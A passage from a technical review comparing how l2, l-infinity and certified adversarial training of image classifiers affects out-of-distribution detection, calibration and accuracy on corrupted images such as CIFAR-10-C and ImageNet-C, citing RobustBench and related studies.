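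| RATIO, attack size 0.5 | Augustin and colleagues | 0.908 | 0.965 |
| Standard | Mirzaei and Mathis | 0.879 | 0.918 |
| Adversarially trained, l-infinity | Mirzaei and Mathis | 0.793 | 0.851 |

Ordinary l2 training clearly lowered AUROC here, and the larger attack lowered it more. That is hard to reconcile with "about level" unless the choice of standard model matters a lot, which it seems to. The standard network in Augustin and colleagues' comparison is strong, with 96.2% clean accuracy and heavy data augmentation. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (2021) collects published results for standard CIFAR-10 models, including four AUROCs on SVHN that range from 0.899 to 0.930. The public l2 model, at 0.919, falls in the middle of that range. So an l2 model can match a typical standard model from the literature and still have a lower AUROC than the same network with standard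 training. RobustBench compares every robust model with a single standard one, a WideResNet-28-10, so it can't distinguish the two cases.

The advantage of l2 over l-infinity is also less certain than it looks. One can convert an AUROC into a distance between the known and unknown scores. Suppose that both sets of scores follow bell curves of equal width, on some scale that preserves their order. Then

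AUROC = Φ(d / √2),

where d is the distance between the two centres in standard deviations and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. On CIFAR-100, l-infinity training reduced d from about 1.65 to 1.16, and l2 training at 0.5 reduced it from 1.95 to 1.48. On SVHN, the reductions were from 1.97 to 1.47 and from 2.62 to 2.14. All four come to roughly half a standard deviation.

This rough calculation compares two papers with different networks and training recipes, but it provides no evidence that l2 training harmed detection less than l-infinity training, each relative to its own baseline. If l2 models do detect better at the usual budgets, attack size remains a plausible reason. The usual l-infinity budget allows changes with a Euclidean length about 3.5 times that allowed by the usual l2 budget. AUROC fell as the attack size rose from 0.25 to 0.5, so it might well fall further at larger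 sizes.

### Lowering confidence around unknown images

RATIO, the exception in RobustBench, adds a second term to the adversarial training objective:

min over θ of { E_known [ max over ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε₁ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ] + λ E_unknown [ max over ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε₂ of L(θ, x + δ, u) ] }.

The first term is ordinary l2 adversarial training on CIFAR-10, with ε₁ set to 0.25 or 0.5. Augustin and colleagues took the unlabelled pictures for the second term from a collection of 80 million tiny images. The target u is a uniform label, with probability 1/K for each of the K classes. The weight λ reflects how often the developer expects unknown images relative to known ones.

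With this target, the cross-entropy loss is the average of −log p over the K class probabilities p. For ten classes, the loss is smallest, at 2.30, when the network gives every class 10%. If the network gives one class 91% and each of the others 1%, the loss is 4.15. Training therefore pushes the network to give all classes equal probability on unknown images.

The inner maximum extends this to the neighbourhood of each unknown image. An attack searches within a Euclidean distance of 1 for the version of the image on which the network's prediction is furthest from uniform, and the training step then reduces the loss there. Outlier exposure, an older method, uses the same target without this search. It lowers confidence on the unknown images themselves but leaves nearby points where confidence is high, which someone attacking the detector can find.

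Adding the second term to l2 training at 0.5 raised AUROC from 0.853 to 0.908 on CIFAR-100 and from 0.935 to 0.965 on SVHN, nearly back to the standard network's level. Robust accuracy also rose, from 70.4% to 73.3%. Augustin and colleagues suggest that the additional images reduce overfitting, since both terms train the network to respond consistently to small changes.

This RATIO model averaged 0.956 over six unknown sets, including classroom photographs and two kinds of noise, compared with 0.942 for the standard network. But RATIO had also trained on unknown images, which the standard network had not. Outlier exposure, which uses such images without training for robustness, averaged 0.965. RATIO's lead over standard training therefore probably comes from the extra images, and adversarial training probably still lowers the average slightly. CIFAR-100 is also a slightly easy test for RATIO,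 because its images come from the same collection of 80 million as RATIO's extra training images.

The evidence for an l-infinity version is mixed. In *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!*, Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2022) tested ALOE, which has the same objective but uses l-infinity attacks. Its AUROC averaged 0.843 over eight unknown sets, compared with 0.735 for ordinary l-infinity training. Mirzaei and Mathis report 0.788 for ALOE on CIFAR-100, no better than their ordinary adversarially trained model. *RODEO* reports 0.978 for the same method on the same pair of datasets. The results may differ because of the attack sizes used in training. Azizmalayeri and colleagues trained at 8/255, while ALOE's developers had used 1/255.

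### Underconfidence does not explain the harm

RobustBench also contains a test of calibration, which is the agreement between a classifier's confidence and its accuracy. If a calibrated model labels 100 images with 70% confidence each, about 70 of the labels are right. To compute the expected calibration error (ECE), Croce and colleagues sorted each model's predictions into 15 bins by confidence and took the weighted average of the gaps:

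ECE = Σ (share of images in bin m) × |accuracy in bin m − mean confidence in bin m|.

The l-infinity models had an average error of 21%, compared with 4% for the standard model. Most of them were underconfident, meaning their accuracy was higher than their confidence. Most l2 models were also underconfident, although one had an error of only 1.41%.

AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence scores, so halving every score would leave it unchanged. It falls only when unknown images score higher than known ones more often. Lower confidence on all images therefore can't alone explain why robust models detect unknown images poorly, and their scores for known and unknown images must overlap more.

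Temperature rescaling, the usual correction for miscalibration, can change how images rank by confidence. It divides all of a network's class scores by a constant T before the softmax. Suppose two images each have a top probability of 73%, with the rest on a single rival class for the first image and spread evenly over nine classes for the second. Setting T to 2 lowers the first image's top probability to 62% and the second's to 35%, so the second would fall behind even if it had started slightly higher. Such reordering seems to matter little in practice, as Augustin and colleagues report that rescaling had only a minor influence on AUROC.

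Their models are good evidence that underconfidence and poor detection are separate problems. Before rescaling, the RATIO model trained at 0.5 was severely underconfident, with a calibration error of 25.0%, because half of its training images had a uniform target. The ordinary l2 model had a calibration error of 2.0% but was worse at detecting out-of-distribution inputs.

After rescaling, the ordinary l2 model's average confidence on unknown images was 55.8%, compared with 62.0% for the standard network. But it was worse at separating unknown images from known ones, with an average AUROC of 0.889 over the six unknown sets, compared with 0.942. Its confidence on known images must therefore have been lower or more spread out than the standard network's, and this increased the overlap by more than its lower confidence on unknown images reduced it.

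Song and colleagues looked for the overlap in the features from the network's last convolutional layer, which they projected onto a plane with t-SNE, a method that tries to keep similar items together. CIFAR-10 images were clearly separate from the unknown ones in the standard network, but the two groups overlapped considerably in the adversarially trained network. The plots fit the idea that adversarial training discards features that would have distinguished known from unknown images, though they are only suggestive because t-SNE can distort distances.

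### Confidence in a larger set of models

*Robust Models are less Over-Confident* (Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues, 2022) compared 71 l-infinity models from RobustBench with standard networks of the same architectures. The robust models were less confident on both correct and incorrect predictions. This agrees with RobustBench's finding, though the paper presents it more favourably, as a way to reduce overconfidence.

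Grabinski and colleagues report an average calibration error of 0.19 for the robust CIFAR-10 models, close to RobustBench's 21%, but 0.67 for the standard ones, where RobustBench reports 4%. The 0.67 can't be the usual expected calibration error (ECE). If a network is 95% accurate and overconfident throughout, its ECE is at most 5%, since confidence can't exceed 100%. The figure looks more like the average confidence of standard networks on their mistakes, so it isn't a reason to doubt RobustBench's 4%.

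Architecture also affects confidence. Two designs in the study, one with hypersphere embedding and the other an ensemble of three networks, had unusually low confidence with or without adversarial training. The model with RobustBench's worst calibration error, 70%, appears to use the hypersphere design, so robustness probably didn't cause that error.

The choice of test images can change whether a model is underconfident or overconfident. The public l2 model was underconfident in RobustBench, but Augustin and colleagues found it overconfident. They measured calibration on CIFAR-10.1, whose images are harder, so the model made more mistakes at the same confidence.

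Grabinski and colleagues measured how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, but did not test unknown classes. On unaltered CIFAR images, robust and standard networks did about equally well. On ImageNet, where they had only a few models, the standard network did best. So although the robust networks were less confident in their mistakes, their confidence was no better at ranking right answers above wrong ones, even for known classes.

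### Clean accuracy as a partial explanation

Robust models are usually less accurate, and less accurate classifiers tend to be worse at detecting out-of-distribution inputs. *A framework for benchmarking class-out-of-distribution detection and its application to ImageNet* (Galil, 2023) reports a positive correlation between the accuracy of 525 ImageNet classifiers and how well they detect unknown classes. Azizmalayeri and colleagues give lower accuracy as one reason adversarial training harms detection.

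Some results from l2 training fit this. Augustin and colleagues trained one network with TRADES's original settings and another with their own. The second had both higher clean accuracy (90.9% versus 86.2%) and higher average AUROC (0.888 versus 0.818).

But accuracy can't fully explain the differences in detection. Outside data raised the clean accuracy of RobustBench's l-infinity models without a matching improvement in detection. And at an attack size of 0.5, RATIO and ordinary l2 training gave almost the same clean accuracy (91.1% and 90.8%) but AUROCs of 0.908 and 0.853 for detecting CIFAR-100 images.

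*One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) tested 56 ImageNet ResNet-50s trained with different recipes. Out-of-distribution detection improved with accuracy up to the level of the ordinary baseline, then declined as advanced recipes raised accuracy further.

### Other scores and other unknown images

Krumpl and colleagues found that the best of 21 detectors depended strongly on how the network had been trained. RobustBench's result is therefore specific to maximum softmax probability, and a different score could narrow or widen the gap between robust and standard models.

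The choice of out-of-distribution images matters just as much. In Augustin and colleagues' tests, the public l2 model had nearly the same AUROC as the standard network on smoothed noise (0.937 against 0.943). On images in which every pixel value is random, its AUROC was 0.461, worse than guessing, while the standard network's was 0.950. RobustBench's three sets include neither kind of noise.

All of RobustBench's detection results come from 32 by 32 pixel images, but l2 training also harms detection on larger ones. Augustin and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on full-size ImageNet images grouped into nine broad classes. With an l2 attack size of 3.5, AUROC fell from 0.906 to 0.798 on flowers, from 0.916 to 0.838 on food and from 0.939 to 0.863 on cars. By contrast, *Boosting Out-of-distribution Detection with Typical Features* (2022) reports that attack size had little influence on most detectors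 across its eight l2-trained ImageNet ResNet-50s.

Croce and colleagues address only whether robust models do worse at detection than a standard model, not whether detection gets steadily worse as robustness increases. Corso, Karamadian and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Assessment of the Reliability of Machine Learning Systems*, evaluated over 500 models on several real-world tasks and found adversarial robustness, calibration and OOD detection largely independent of one another, with a few exceptions that seemed specific to particular datasets.

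## Controlled experiments on attack norm, attack size and distribution shift

RobustBench's l2 models are more accurate on corrupted images than its l-infinity models, but the attacks used to train them differ in size as well as norm. Training the same network against several attack sizes in each norm can separate the effects of norm and size. It also shows whether accuracy under distribution shift keeps rising with attack size or peaks and then falls. These experiments require a lot of compute, so most use small ResNets.

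### The best attack size for corrupted images

Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion, in *On the effectiveness of adversarial training against common corruptions*, trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 with l-infinity attacks of size 0.1/255 to 16/255 and l2 attacks of size 0.01 to 1. Standard training gave 74.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C. L-infinity training raised this to 82.7% at size 1/255, but accuracy at the usual size of 8/255 was 73.8%, slightly below standard training. Accuracy with l2 training peaked at 83.4% at size 0.1, then fell to 79.4% at the usual 0.5 and 73.7% at 1.

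The best sizes were therefore an eighth of the usual l-infinity budget and a fifth of the usual l2 budget. At those sizes, clean accuracy was 93.3% and 93.6% respectively, compared with 95.1% for standard training. Kireev and colleagues explain the peak as a trade-off in which adversarial training makes the network less sensitive to corruptions, but larger attacks lower its clean accuracy and, with it, its accuracy on corrupted images. They chose the sizes using the same 15 corruptions on which they report results, which could have inflated those results, but using four other corruptions led to the same sizes on CIFAR-10.

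The poor result at 8/255 seems to conflict with RobustBench, where l-infinity models trained at that attack size beat the standard model by at least 2.9 points. But those models were WideResNet-70-16s, which are far larger than a ResNet-18. Kireev and colleagues also point to network size, along with training settings, to explain why Ford and colleagues (2019) found a gain at 8/255 with a WideResNet-28-10. Whether l-infinity training at the usual 8/255 helps on CIFAR-10-C therefore seems to depend on the network, whereas training at a small attack size helped both architectures that Kireev and colleagues tried.

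Training against l2 attacks of only 0.1 helps, which is surprising because the corruptions in CIFAR-10-C change an image by an average Euclidean length of between 0.4 and 13, depending on type and strength. Training on random noise uses much larger changes, but this can hurt accuracy. A network trained only on noisy images, with a standard deviation of 0.05 per pixel value, did best on noise of about that strength and worse on weaker noise. It got 80.5% on CIFAR-10-C, while a network trained with noise on only half of its images got 85.0%. Adversarial training doesn't have this problem, probably because an attacker may use any perturbation up to the limit, whereas random noise on thousands of pixel values nearly always has about the same Euclidean length.

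Training with small attacks also avoids most of the calibration problem seen in RobustBench, whose l-infinity models had an average calibration error of 21% on clean images. At the best attack sizes, Kireev and colleagues measured errors of 3.9% for l-infinity and 3.7% for l2, compared with 2.9% for the standard network. On corrupted images, the error fell from 16.6% for the standard network to 10.8% for l-infinity and 10.5% for l2.

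### Norm or attack strength

At the usual attack sizes, the l2 ResNet-18 was 5.6 points more accurate on corrupted images than the l-infinity one, similar to the lead of 5.4 to 8.5 points in RobustBench. With the best attack size for each norm, the lead shrank to 0.7 points, and it was the same for a WideResNet-28-10 (85.5% against 84.8%).

The comparison at the usual sizes is flawed because Kireev and colleagues used a ten-step attack for training at 8/255 but a single-step attack for the l2 networks. They used ten steps at 8/255 because single-step training at large sizes can produce networks that resist only single-step attacks. The difference in steps is unlikely to account for most of the 5.6 points, because l2 accuracy also fell steeply as the attack grew while the number of steps stayed at one.

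The norms can also be compared by the longest perturbation each attack allows, and on that basis l2 training has no clear advantage. An l-infinity attack of 1/255 on a CIFAR-10 image can have a Euclidean length of up to 0.22. The network trained on it got 82.7%, and the one trained on l2 attacks of 0.2 got 82.9%. An l-infinity attack of 8/255 can have a length of up to 1.74. The network trained on it got 73.8%, while the one trained on l2 attacks of only 1 got 73.7%.

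Most of the l2 lead on CIFAR-10-C therefore arises because the usual l2 attack is weaker. One RobustBench l2 model leads an l-infinity model of equal clean accuracy by 3.1 points, but this gap is harder to interpret because only the l-infinity model used outside data.

### Which corruptions improve and which get worse

The average over 15 corruptions includes large gains on some and large losses on others. The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of Kireev and colleagues' l2 networks on some of these corruptions.

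| Corruption | Standard | l2, size 0.1 | l2, size 0.5 | l2, size 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impulse noise | 51.5 | 75.1 | 79.7 | 75.0 |
| Glass blur | 56.6 | 77.2 | 81.5 | 76.7 |
| JPEG compression | 79.3 | 90.2 | 86.7 | 81.5 |
| Frost | 80.6 | 86.9 | 79.7 | 71.5 |
| Brightness | 93.3 | 92.0 | 85.4 | 79.0 |
| Fog | 88.5 | 77.5 | 61.5 | 54.1 |
| Contrast | 76.4 | 63.5 | 50.5 | 44.0 |
| Average of all 15 | 74.6 | 83.4 | 79.4 | 73.7 |

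The three kinds of noise account for about two thirds of the average gain at an attack size of 0.1. On the other 12 corruptions, the gain averages a little under 4 points. At the usual size of 0.5, the l2 network is about 1.6 points less accurate than the standard one on those 12, so its higher overall average comes entirely from the three kinds of noise. Accuracy on fog and contrast falls even at the smallest size tested, 0.01.

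Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, explain this pattern through spatial frequency. Any image is a sum of wave patterns, from slow changes across the whole picture (low frequencies) to alternations between neighbouring pixels (high frequencies). Natural images consist mostly of low frequencies. Random noise is spread evenly over all frequencies, so a much larger share of it is high-frequency. Many kinds of blur mainly alter high frequencies, while fog and reduced contrast mainly alter low ones. Yin and colleagues propose that adversarial training teaches a network to ignore high frequencies and depend more on low ones, which helps when a corruption damages the high frequencies and hurts when it damages the low ones.

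They tested this on CIFAR-10 with three WideResNet-28-10s, one trained normally, one with Gaussian noise and one adversarially. They first added a single wave pattern with an l2 norm of 4 to each test image, and repeated this for every frequency. The normally trained network made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. The other two were far more robust at high frequencies and slightly less robust at the very lowest. *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (2023) credits Tsuzuku and Sato (2019) with similar findings.

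A second test used random noise of length 8, restricted to a band of frequencies. When the noise contained only the lowest frequencies, the standard network made less than half as many errors as the other two networks. The other two did much better than the standard network on high-frequency noise.

In the most direct test, Yin and colleagues put a low-pass filter, which removes high frequencies, in front of a network trained without adversarial training. Accuracy rose from 57% to 88% under glass blur and from 73% to 92% on pixelated images, but fell from 90% to 82% in fog and from 82% to 69% under reduced contrast. Adversarial training changes accuracy in the same directions, so a bias towards low frequencies is enough to produce much of the pattern. But it doesn't fully explain the gains on noise. Under shot noise, the filter raised accuracy from 68% to 74%, while adversarial training raised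 it to 83%.

To compare corruptions on one scale, Yin and colleagues calculated the share of each corruption's energy that lies in the high frequencies:

high-frequency share = ‖H(C(x) − x)‖² / ‖C(x) − x‖²,

where C(x) is the corrupted image and H keeps only the high frequencies. The gain from adversarial training tended to increase with this share.

But the explanation fails for fog. Yin and colleagues trained a network on random noise with the same average strength as fog at every frequency. The network became more robust to low-frequency wave patterns, as expected, but its accuracy in fog fell from 96% to 91% at the mildest strength and from 74% to 46% at the heaviest. They suggest that a network can easily learn to ignore high frequencies but not low ones, because low frequencies carry most of the content of natural images. *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency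 biased models* (2021) also describes robustness to fog and contrast as harder to obtain.

Loss of contrast may be a better explanation for these two corruptions, though neither paper tested it. Both corruptions shrink the differences between an object and its surroundings, and adversarial training teaches a network to ignore small differences. This would explain why noise with fog's frequencies is a poor substitute for fog, since the noise adds variation without shrinking the differences already there. It would also explain why, at an attack size of 0.1, the l2 network lost only 1.3 points on brightened images, about as much as on clean ones. The frequency account predicts a loss there because brightening is a low-frequency change.

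Training can improve accuracy on noise without the losses on fog and contrast. AutoAugment, which trains on a learned mixture of image transformations, raised accuracy from 54% to 86% on impulse noise, from 90% to 95% on fog and from 82% to 95% on reduced contrast, even though Yin and colleagues had removed the transformations that directly change brightness and contrast.

### Why the gains are smaller on ImageNet-C

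Kireev and colleagues repeated their search for the best attack size on ImageNet-100, which has every tenth ImageNet class at full image size. Accuracy on the corrupted images was 47.5% with standard training, 47.7% with l-infinity training and 48.4% with l2 training. Even the best attack sizes hardly helped, so the usual sizes are not the only reason adversarially trained models do poorly on ImageNet-C.

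In *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) studied larger attacks on the full ImageNet. They tested 20 adversarially trained networks published by Salman and colleagues, all trained with the same recipe. There was a ResNet-18 and a ResNet-50 for each of five l2 attack sizes from 0.25 to 5 and five l-infinity sizes from 0.5/255 to 8/255. The ratio of ImageNet-C accuracy to ImageNet accuracy was about the same for all 20 and for the standard networks.

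A constant ratio means that accuracy on corrupted images falls along with clean accuracy. Training the ResNet-50 at the usual l-infinity size of 4/255 lowered its clean accuracy from 75.8% to 63.9%, so if the standard network labelled 40% of the corrupted images correctly, the robust one would label about 34% correctly. On CIFAR-10, however, Kireev and colleagues' best l2 training raised the ratio from 78% to 89%. Moayeri and colleagues' ImageNet-C figures cover noise, blur and digital corruptions but not weather corruptions such as fog, so the robust networks might do worse on the full benchmark.

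Image size may be part of the reason. An ImageNet image has 49 times as many pixel values as a CIFAR-10 image, so noise of the same visible strength has seven times the Euclidean length. The l2 attack used in training would presumably have to grow too to give similar protection. But when Kireev and colleagues tried l2 sizes from 0.02 to 0.2 on ImageNet-100, the best size was below the top of the range, so larger attacks apparently lost more accuracy than they gained.

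Larger random perturbations did work on ImageNet-100. Adding Gaussian noise to half of the training images gave 55.2% accuracy on the corrupted images, almost 7 points more than l2 training, whereas on CIFAR-10-C its lead was only 1.6 points. Although the noise overlaps with the test corruptions, this suggests that networks can learn to handle corrupted ImageNet images, and that adversarial training at practical attack sizes is an inefficient way to teach them.

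The best attack size also depends on the type of shift. On the part of ImageNet-R that shares classes with ImageNet-100, the standard, l-infinity and l2 networks all got 33.2%. Yet ten of the eleven architectures that Liu and colleagues trained with attacks of size 4/255 improved on ImageNet-R. The small attacks that work well for corruptions may be too weak to change how a network classifies paintings and toys.

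### Backgrounds and other spurious features

Moayeri and colleagues found that the ratio of ObjectNet to ImageNet accuracy was lower for their 20 adversarially trained networks than for standard networks. They take this as a sign that adversarial training makes networks rely more on spurious features. The corruptions in ImageNet-C damage the object and its background alike, so a background associated with a class in training remains a useful cue there, but often not in ObjectNet.

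The ratio of ObjectNet accuracy to clean accuracy is weak evidence by itself, because it also falls with clean accuracy among standard networks. In Liu and colleagues' figures, a standard ResNet-152 keeps 26% of its clean accuracy on ObjectNet, while a less accurate standard VGG19 keeps 19%. A robust network with lower clean accuracy should therefore have a lower ratio even if it uses backgrounds no more than standard networks do. ObjectNet also changes more than just the background, so tests that alter only the background are more convincing.

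One such test uses ImageNet-9, which groups some ImageNet classes into nine broad ones and pastes the objects onto new backgrounds. The backgrounds come from other images of the same class in one version and from randomly chosen images in the other. The background gap is the difference in accuracy between the two versions. Nine of the ten l2 networks had a larger gap than the standard network, but only five of the ten l-infinity networks did. An l2 ResNet-50 trained on attacks of size 5 lost 18.9% of its accuracy when the backgrounds became random, compared with 9.7% for the standard ResNet-50.

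Waterbirds, an artificial dataset of birds pasted onto landscapes, gave a similar result. In training, 95% of land birds and water birds appear on a matching background. Moayeri and colleagues kept each network's features fixed and trained only a new final layer to tell the two kinds of bird apart. The accuracy gap between birds on matching and mismatched backgrounds was larger for all ten l2 networks and six of the ten l-infinity networks than for the standard network. In both tests, the gap grew almost steadily with attack size.

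The third kind of test adds noise to one region of an image at a time. If noise on the object lowers accuracy much more than noise on the background, the network depends mainly on the object. Moayeri and colleagues measured this on two datasets that mark the relevant regions, RIVAL10 (ten broad classes) and Salient ImageNet-1M (all 1,000 ImageNet classes). On both datasets, l2 training reduced the networks' dependence on the object relative to the background, and larger attacks reduced it more. L-infinity training reduced it only on RIVAL10. Moayeri and colleagues suspect that spurious features are stronger in RIVAL10, because a background that fits one of ten broad classes rarely fits another. This would agree with their linear model, in which l-infinity training increases the use of spurious features only if those features are large in scale.

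Attack strength explained the difference between the norms on CIFAR-10-C, but it can't explain this one. The five l2 and five l-infinity attack sizes form pairs whose clean accuracies differ by at most 3.5 points. Within each pair, the l-infinity attack allows perturbations two to three times as large in l2 norm. Yet more l2 than l-infinity networks had larger gaps than their baselines, the opposite of what we would expect if larger perturbations increased reliance on backgrounds. The norm itself therefore seems to matter here, with l2 the worse of the two.

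Ten WideResNet-50s showed mostly the same pattern, and so did l2 versions of five other architectures. But in a few cases, networks trained with l-infinity attacks relied on backgrounds less than the standard network did, which Moayeri and colleagues say their theory does not explain. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026) analyses conditions under which the trade-off does not hold, and links them to how well the features separate the classes.

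Moayeri and colleagues also tested the reverse relation, whether a spurious feature can make a network more robust. They tinted CIFAR-10 images by raising every value in one colour channel by 0.25. Most images from the first five classes became redder and most from the other five greener, with the tints reversed for the rest. They trained ResNet-18s in the standard way, with up to 19 images of the usual tint for each reversed one, and attacked the networks on test images with the same mix.

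The more reliably the tint went with the class, the higher the accuracy, especially under attack. The difference in accuracy between the most and least reliable tints was up to four times as large under attack as on clean images. This is probably because the tint, at 0.25, is about eight times the usual l-infinity budget of 8/255, so an attacker can erase subtle details of the object but not the tint, which still shows which half of the classes is more likely. Changing the brightness instead of the colour had a similar effect.

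This experiment is artificial, but it shows how a network can gain robust accuracy from a cue that would fail under distribution shift. Robust accuracy is measured on images in which the usual cues still hold, so it doesn't show whether a network depends on the object or on something that usually appears with it.

### Training for several norms

In *Generalist++*, Wang, Mo and colleagues (2025) compared 15 training methods on the same architectures, with attack sizes of 8/255 for l-infinity and about 0.5 for l2. Their own method trains separate copies of a network on different tasks, such as clean images, l-infinity attacks and l2 attacks, and regularly averages the copies' weights. The table shows some of the ResNet-18 results on CIFAR-10, in percent.

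| Training method | Clean | Robust, l-infinity | Robust, l2 | CIFAR-10-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 84.3 | 44.4 | 57.0 | 75.2 |
| TRADES, low weight | 87.9 | 40.3 | 58.0 | 75.1 |
| RMC (several attacks) | 82.0 | 48.3 | 55.6 | 53.9 |
| Generalist, clean and l-infinity | 89.1 | 46.1 | 58.1 | 77.7 |
| Generalist, l-infinity and l2 | 86.9 | 46.2 | 65.1 | 76.4 |
| Generalist, all three | 88.0 | 43.2 | 63.4 | 77.8 |

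Replacing the clean-image copy with an l2 copy raised l2 robustness by 7 points but lowered accuracy on corrupted images by 1.3 points, and by about 1 point when the same replacement was made in a WideResNet. In these experiments, the higher clean accuracy of the model with the clean-image copy seems to have mattered more for corrupted images than the added l2 robustness.

Across all 15 ResNet-18s, l-infinity robust accuracy accounts for less than 1% of the variation in accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, and clean accuracy accounts for about 74%. These figures depend heavily on three methods with very low corruption accuracy, including RMC, the most robust method against l-infinity attacks. Without those three, l-infinity robust accuracy accounts for 35% of the variation and clean accuracy for 65%.

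The low scores may be errors. On CIFAR-10-P, a related set of image sequences with gradually increasing changes, one of the three methods, MSD, gets 48% with a ResNet-18 but 86% with a WideResNet, although the networks' clean accuracies differ by only 3 points. Wang and colleagues also describe their CIFAR-10-C results as accuracy at the highest corruption strength, but most of them are close to what other researchers get when averaging over all five strengths. They did not include a network with standard training, so we can't tell from the results whether any of these methods beats it on corrupted images.

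### Certified training

A network can also become robust without training on attacks. Certified training calculates an upper bound on the loss that any permitted perturbation could cause, and trains the network to reduce that bound. The simplest version converts the permitted range of each pixel value into a range for every unit in the first layer, then the second, and so on up to the class scores. If the correct class has the highest score everywhere in those ranges, then provably no permitted perturbation can make the network misclassify the image.

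*CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2025) compared certified, adversarial and standard training on one convolutional architecture, using l-infinity budgets of 0.1 and 0.3 on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. It then tested the trained networks on MNIST-C, which applies 15 corruptions to the digits, and measured how much of its clean accuracy each network kept.

Certified training often helped on the same corruptions as adversarial training, but it did better on one that reduces digits to their outlines and worse on one that adds a stripe. Both did badly when the images became brighter. Certified training greatly raised the share of accuracy kept on some corruptions and considerably lowered it on others. It usually failed on corruptions where adversarial training also did no better than standard training, so Mao and colleagues suggested that some corruptions are inherently at odds with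 robustness.

Neither the attack size used in training nor the degree of provable robustness predicted performance on corrupted digits well. Networks trained at attack sizes of 0.1 and 0.3 behaved alike on most corruptions, and the ranking of certified methods by provable robustness did not correlate strongly with their ranking on these digits.

Mao and colleagues found a similar pattern on CIFAR-10-C, but the share of accuracy kept is misleading there. At 8/255, the certified network with the highest clean accuracy gets 54.3% of the original CIFAR-10 images right, compared with 91.3% for the same architecture with standard training. Even if the certified network lost no accuracy on corrupted images, it would be about 20 points less accurate on them than Kireev and colleagues' standard ResNet-18.

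## Controlled experiments on training recipe and out-of-distribution detection

Krumpl and colleagues tested 21 detectors on each of 56 ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet, varying only the training recipe. This avoids two limitations of RobustBench's detection results, which come from networks that differ in size and training data and use a single score, the maximum softmax probability.

### One architecture, 56 recipes

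Fifteen of the networks come from one series of adversarial training runs, with l2 attack sizes from 0 to 5 and l-infinity sizes from 0.5/255 to 8/255. The rest include a baseline trained with the original ResNet-50 recipe, networks trained on heavily altered images, networks that first learned features by comparing images with each other, and networks trained with long modern recipes that aim for higher accuracy. None of the networks was tuned to detect unknown images.

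The eight sets of unknown images fall into four groups:

- Near: SSB-Hard and NINCO, whose classes resemble those of ImageNet.
- Far: iNaturalist (plants and animals), Textures and OpenImage-O (varied photographs).
- Extreme: handwritten digits from MNIST and small grey pictures of clothing from Fashion-MNIST.
- Synthetic: artificial images that imitate problems such as a failed camera sensor.

Many detectors have settings that their developers chose for ordinary networks, which could put less common training recipes at a disadvantage. Krumpl and colleagues therefore retuned these settings, using separate known and unknown images.

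Among networks with clean accuracy up to the baseline's 76.19%, detection improved with accuracy (rank correlation 0.38). Among those at or above the baseline, it declined very slightly as accuracy rose (−0.08). The correlation across all the networks was 0.04, which shows neither trend. All three figures pool the 21 detectors, and the differences between detectors add a lot of scatter, so the figures probably understate how closely a network's average detection performance follows its accuracy.

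Most of the networks below the baseline are adversarially trained, so the rise largely reflects the difference between training on strong and weak attacks. AUROC doesn't always rise with accuracy. A network trained only on stylized images had 60.2% clean accuracy and an AUROC of 0.847, averaged over all detectors and unknown sets. The network trained on l-infinity attacks of 4/255 was more accurate, at 63.9%, but had an average AUROC of only 0.803. A network whose spatial filters stayed at random values throughout training had almost normal accuracy (74.9%) but an AUROC of 0.798.

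Results vary just as much above the baseline. A network trained with AugMix had the highest average AUROC of all 56 networks, at 0.897, with 77.6% clean accuracy. The most accurate network, trained with a recent recipe from the TorchVision library, had 80.9% clean accuracy and an AUROC of 0.743, about the same as the network trained on l2 attacks of size 5, which had only 56.2% clean accuracy.

The TorchVision recipe includes MixUp, which blends pairs of training images and their labels, and CutMix, which pastes part of one image into another. Krumpl and colleagues found that these techniques compress the network's internal features into a smaller range, so the scores of known and unknown images overlap more. They set a threshold on the highest class score so that 95% of known images passed. The percentage of unknown images from iNaturalist that also passed was 31% for the baseline, 58% with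 MixUp, 71% with CutMix and 78% with the full TorchVision recipe. Adversarial training is therefore one of several recipes that can harm detection, and some of the others also raise accuracy.

This also helps explain why Galil found a positive correlation between accuracy and detection. Galil's collection mixes many architectures, and larger networks may be better at both tasks. Krumpl and colleagues held the architecture fixed, so they showed little about other designs. They also tested four vision transformers and again found that higher accuracy did not bring better detection, but none of the four was adversarially trained.

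### Attack size and norm

The table gives results for the networks trained on larger attacks, with AUROC averaged over the 21 detectors and eight unknown sets.

| Attack used in training | Clean accuracy | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| None (same training series) | 75.9% | 0.889 |
| l2, 0.5 | 73.2% | 0.875 |
| l2, 1 | 70.5% | 0.860 |
| l2, 3 | 62.9% | 0.799 |
| l2, 5 | 56.2% | 0.744 |
| l-infinity, 0.5/255 | 73.8% | 0.873 |
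| l-infinity, 1/255 | 72.1% | 0.859 |
| l-infinity, 2/255 | 69.1% | 0.834 |
| l-infinity, 4/255 | 63.9% | 0.803 |
| l-infinity, 8/255 | 54.6% | 0.706 |

Attacks of l2 size 0.25 or less made almost no difference to detection, with AUROCs of 0.879 to 0.889. Beyond that, detection got worse with every increase in size, in both norms. *Boosting Out-of-distribution Detection with Typical Features* claims that attack size has little influence on most detectors, which fits the results for small attacks but not for large ones.

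There is no sign here that l2 training harms detection much less than l-infinity training does. Interpolating between the l2 networks suggests that an l2 network with the same clean accuracy as the l-infinity networks trained at 0.5/255 to 4/255 would have an AUROC 0.005 to 0.015 higher. This difference is small given that the comparison uses one network per attack size.

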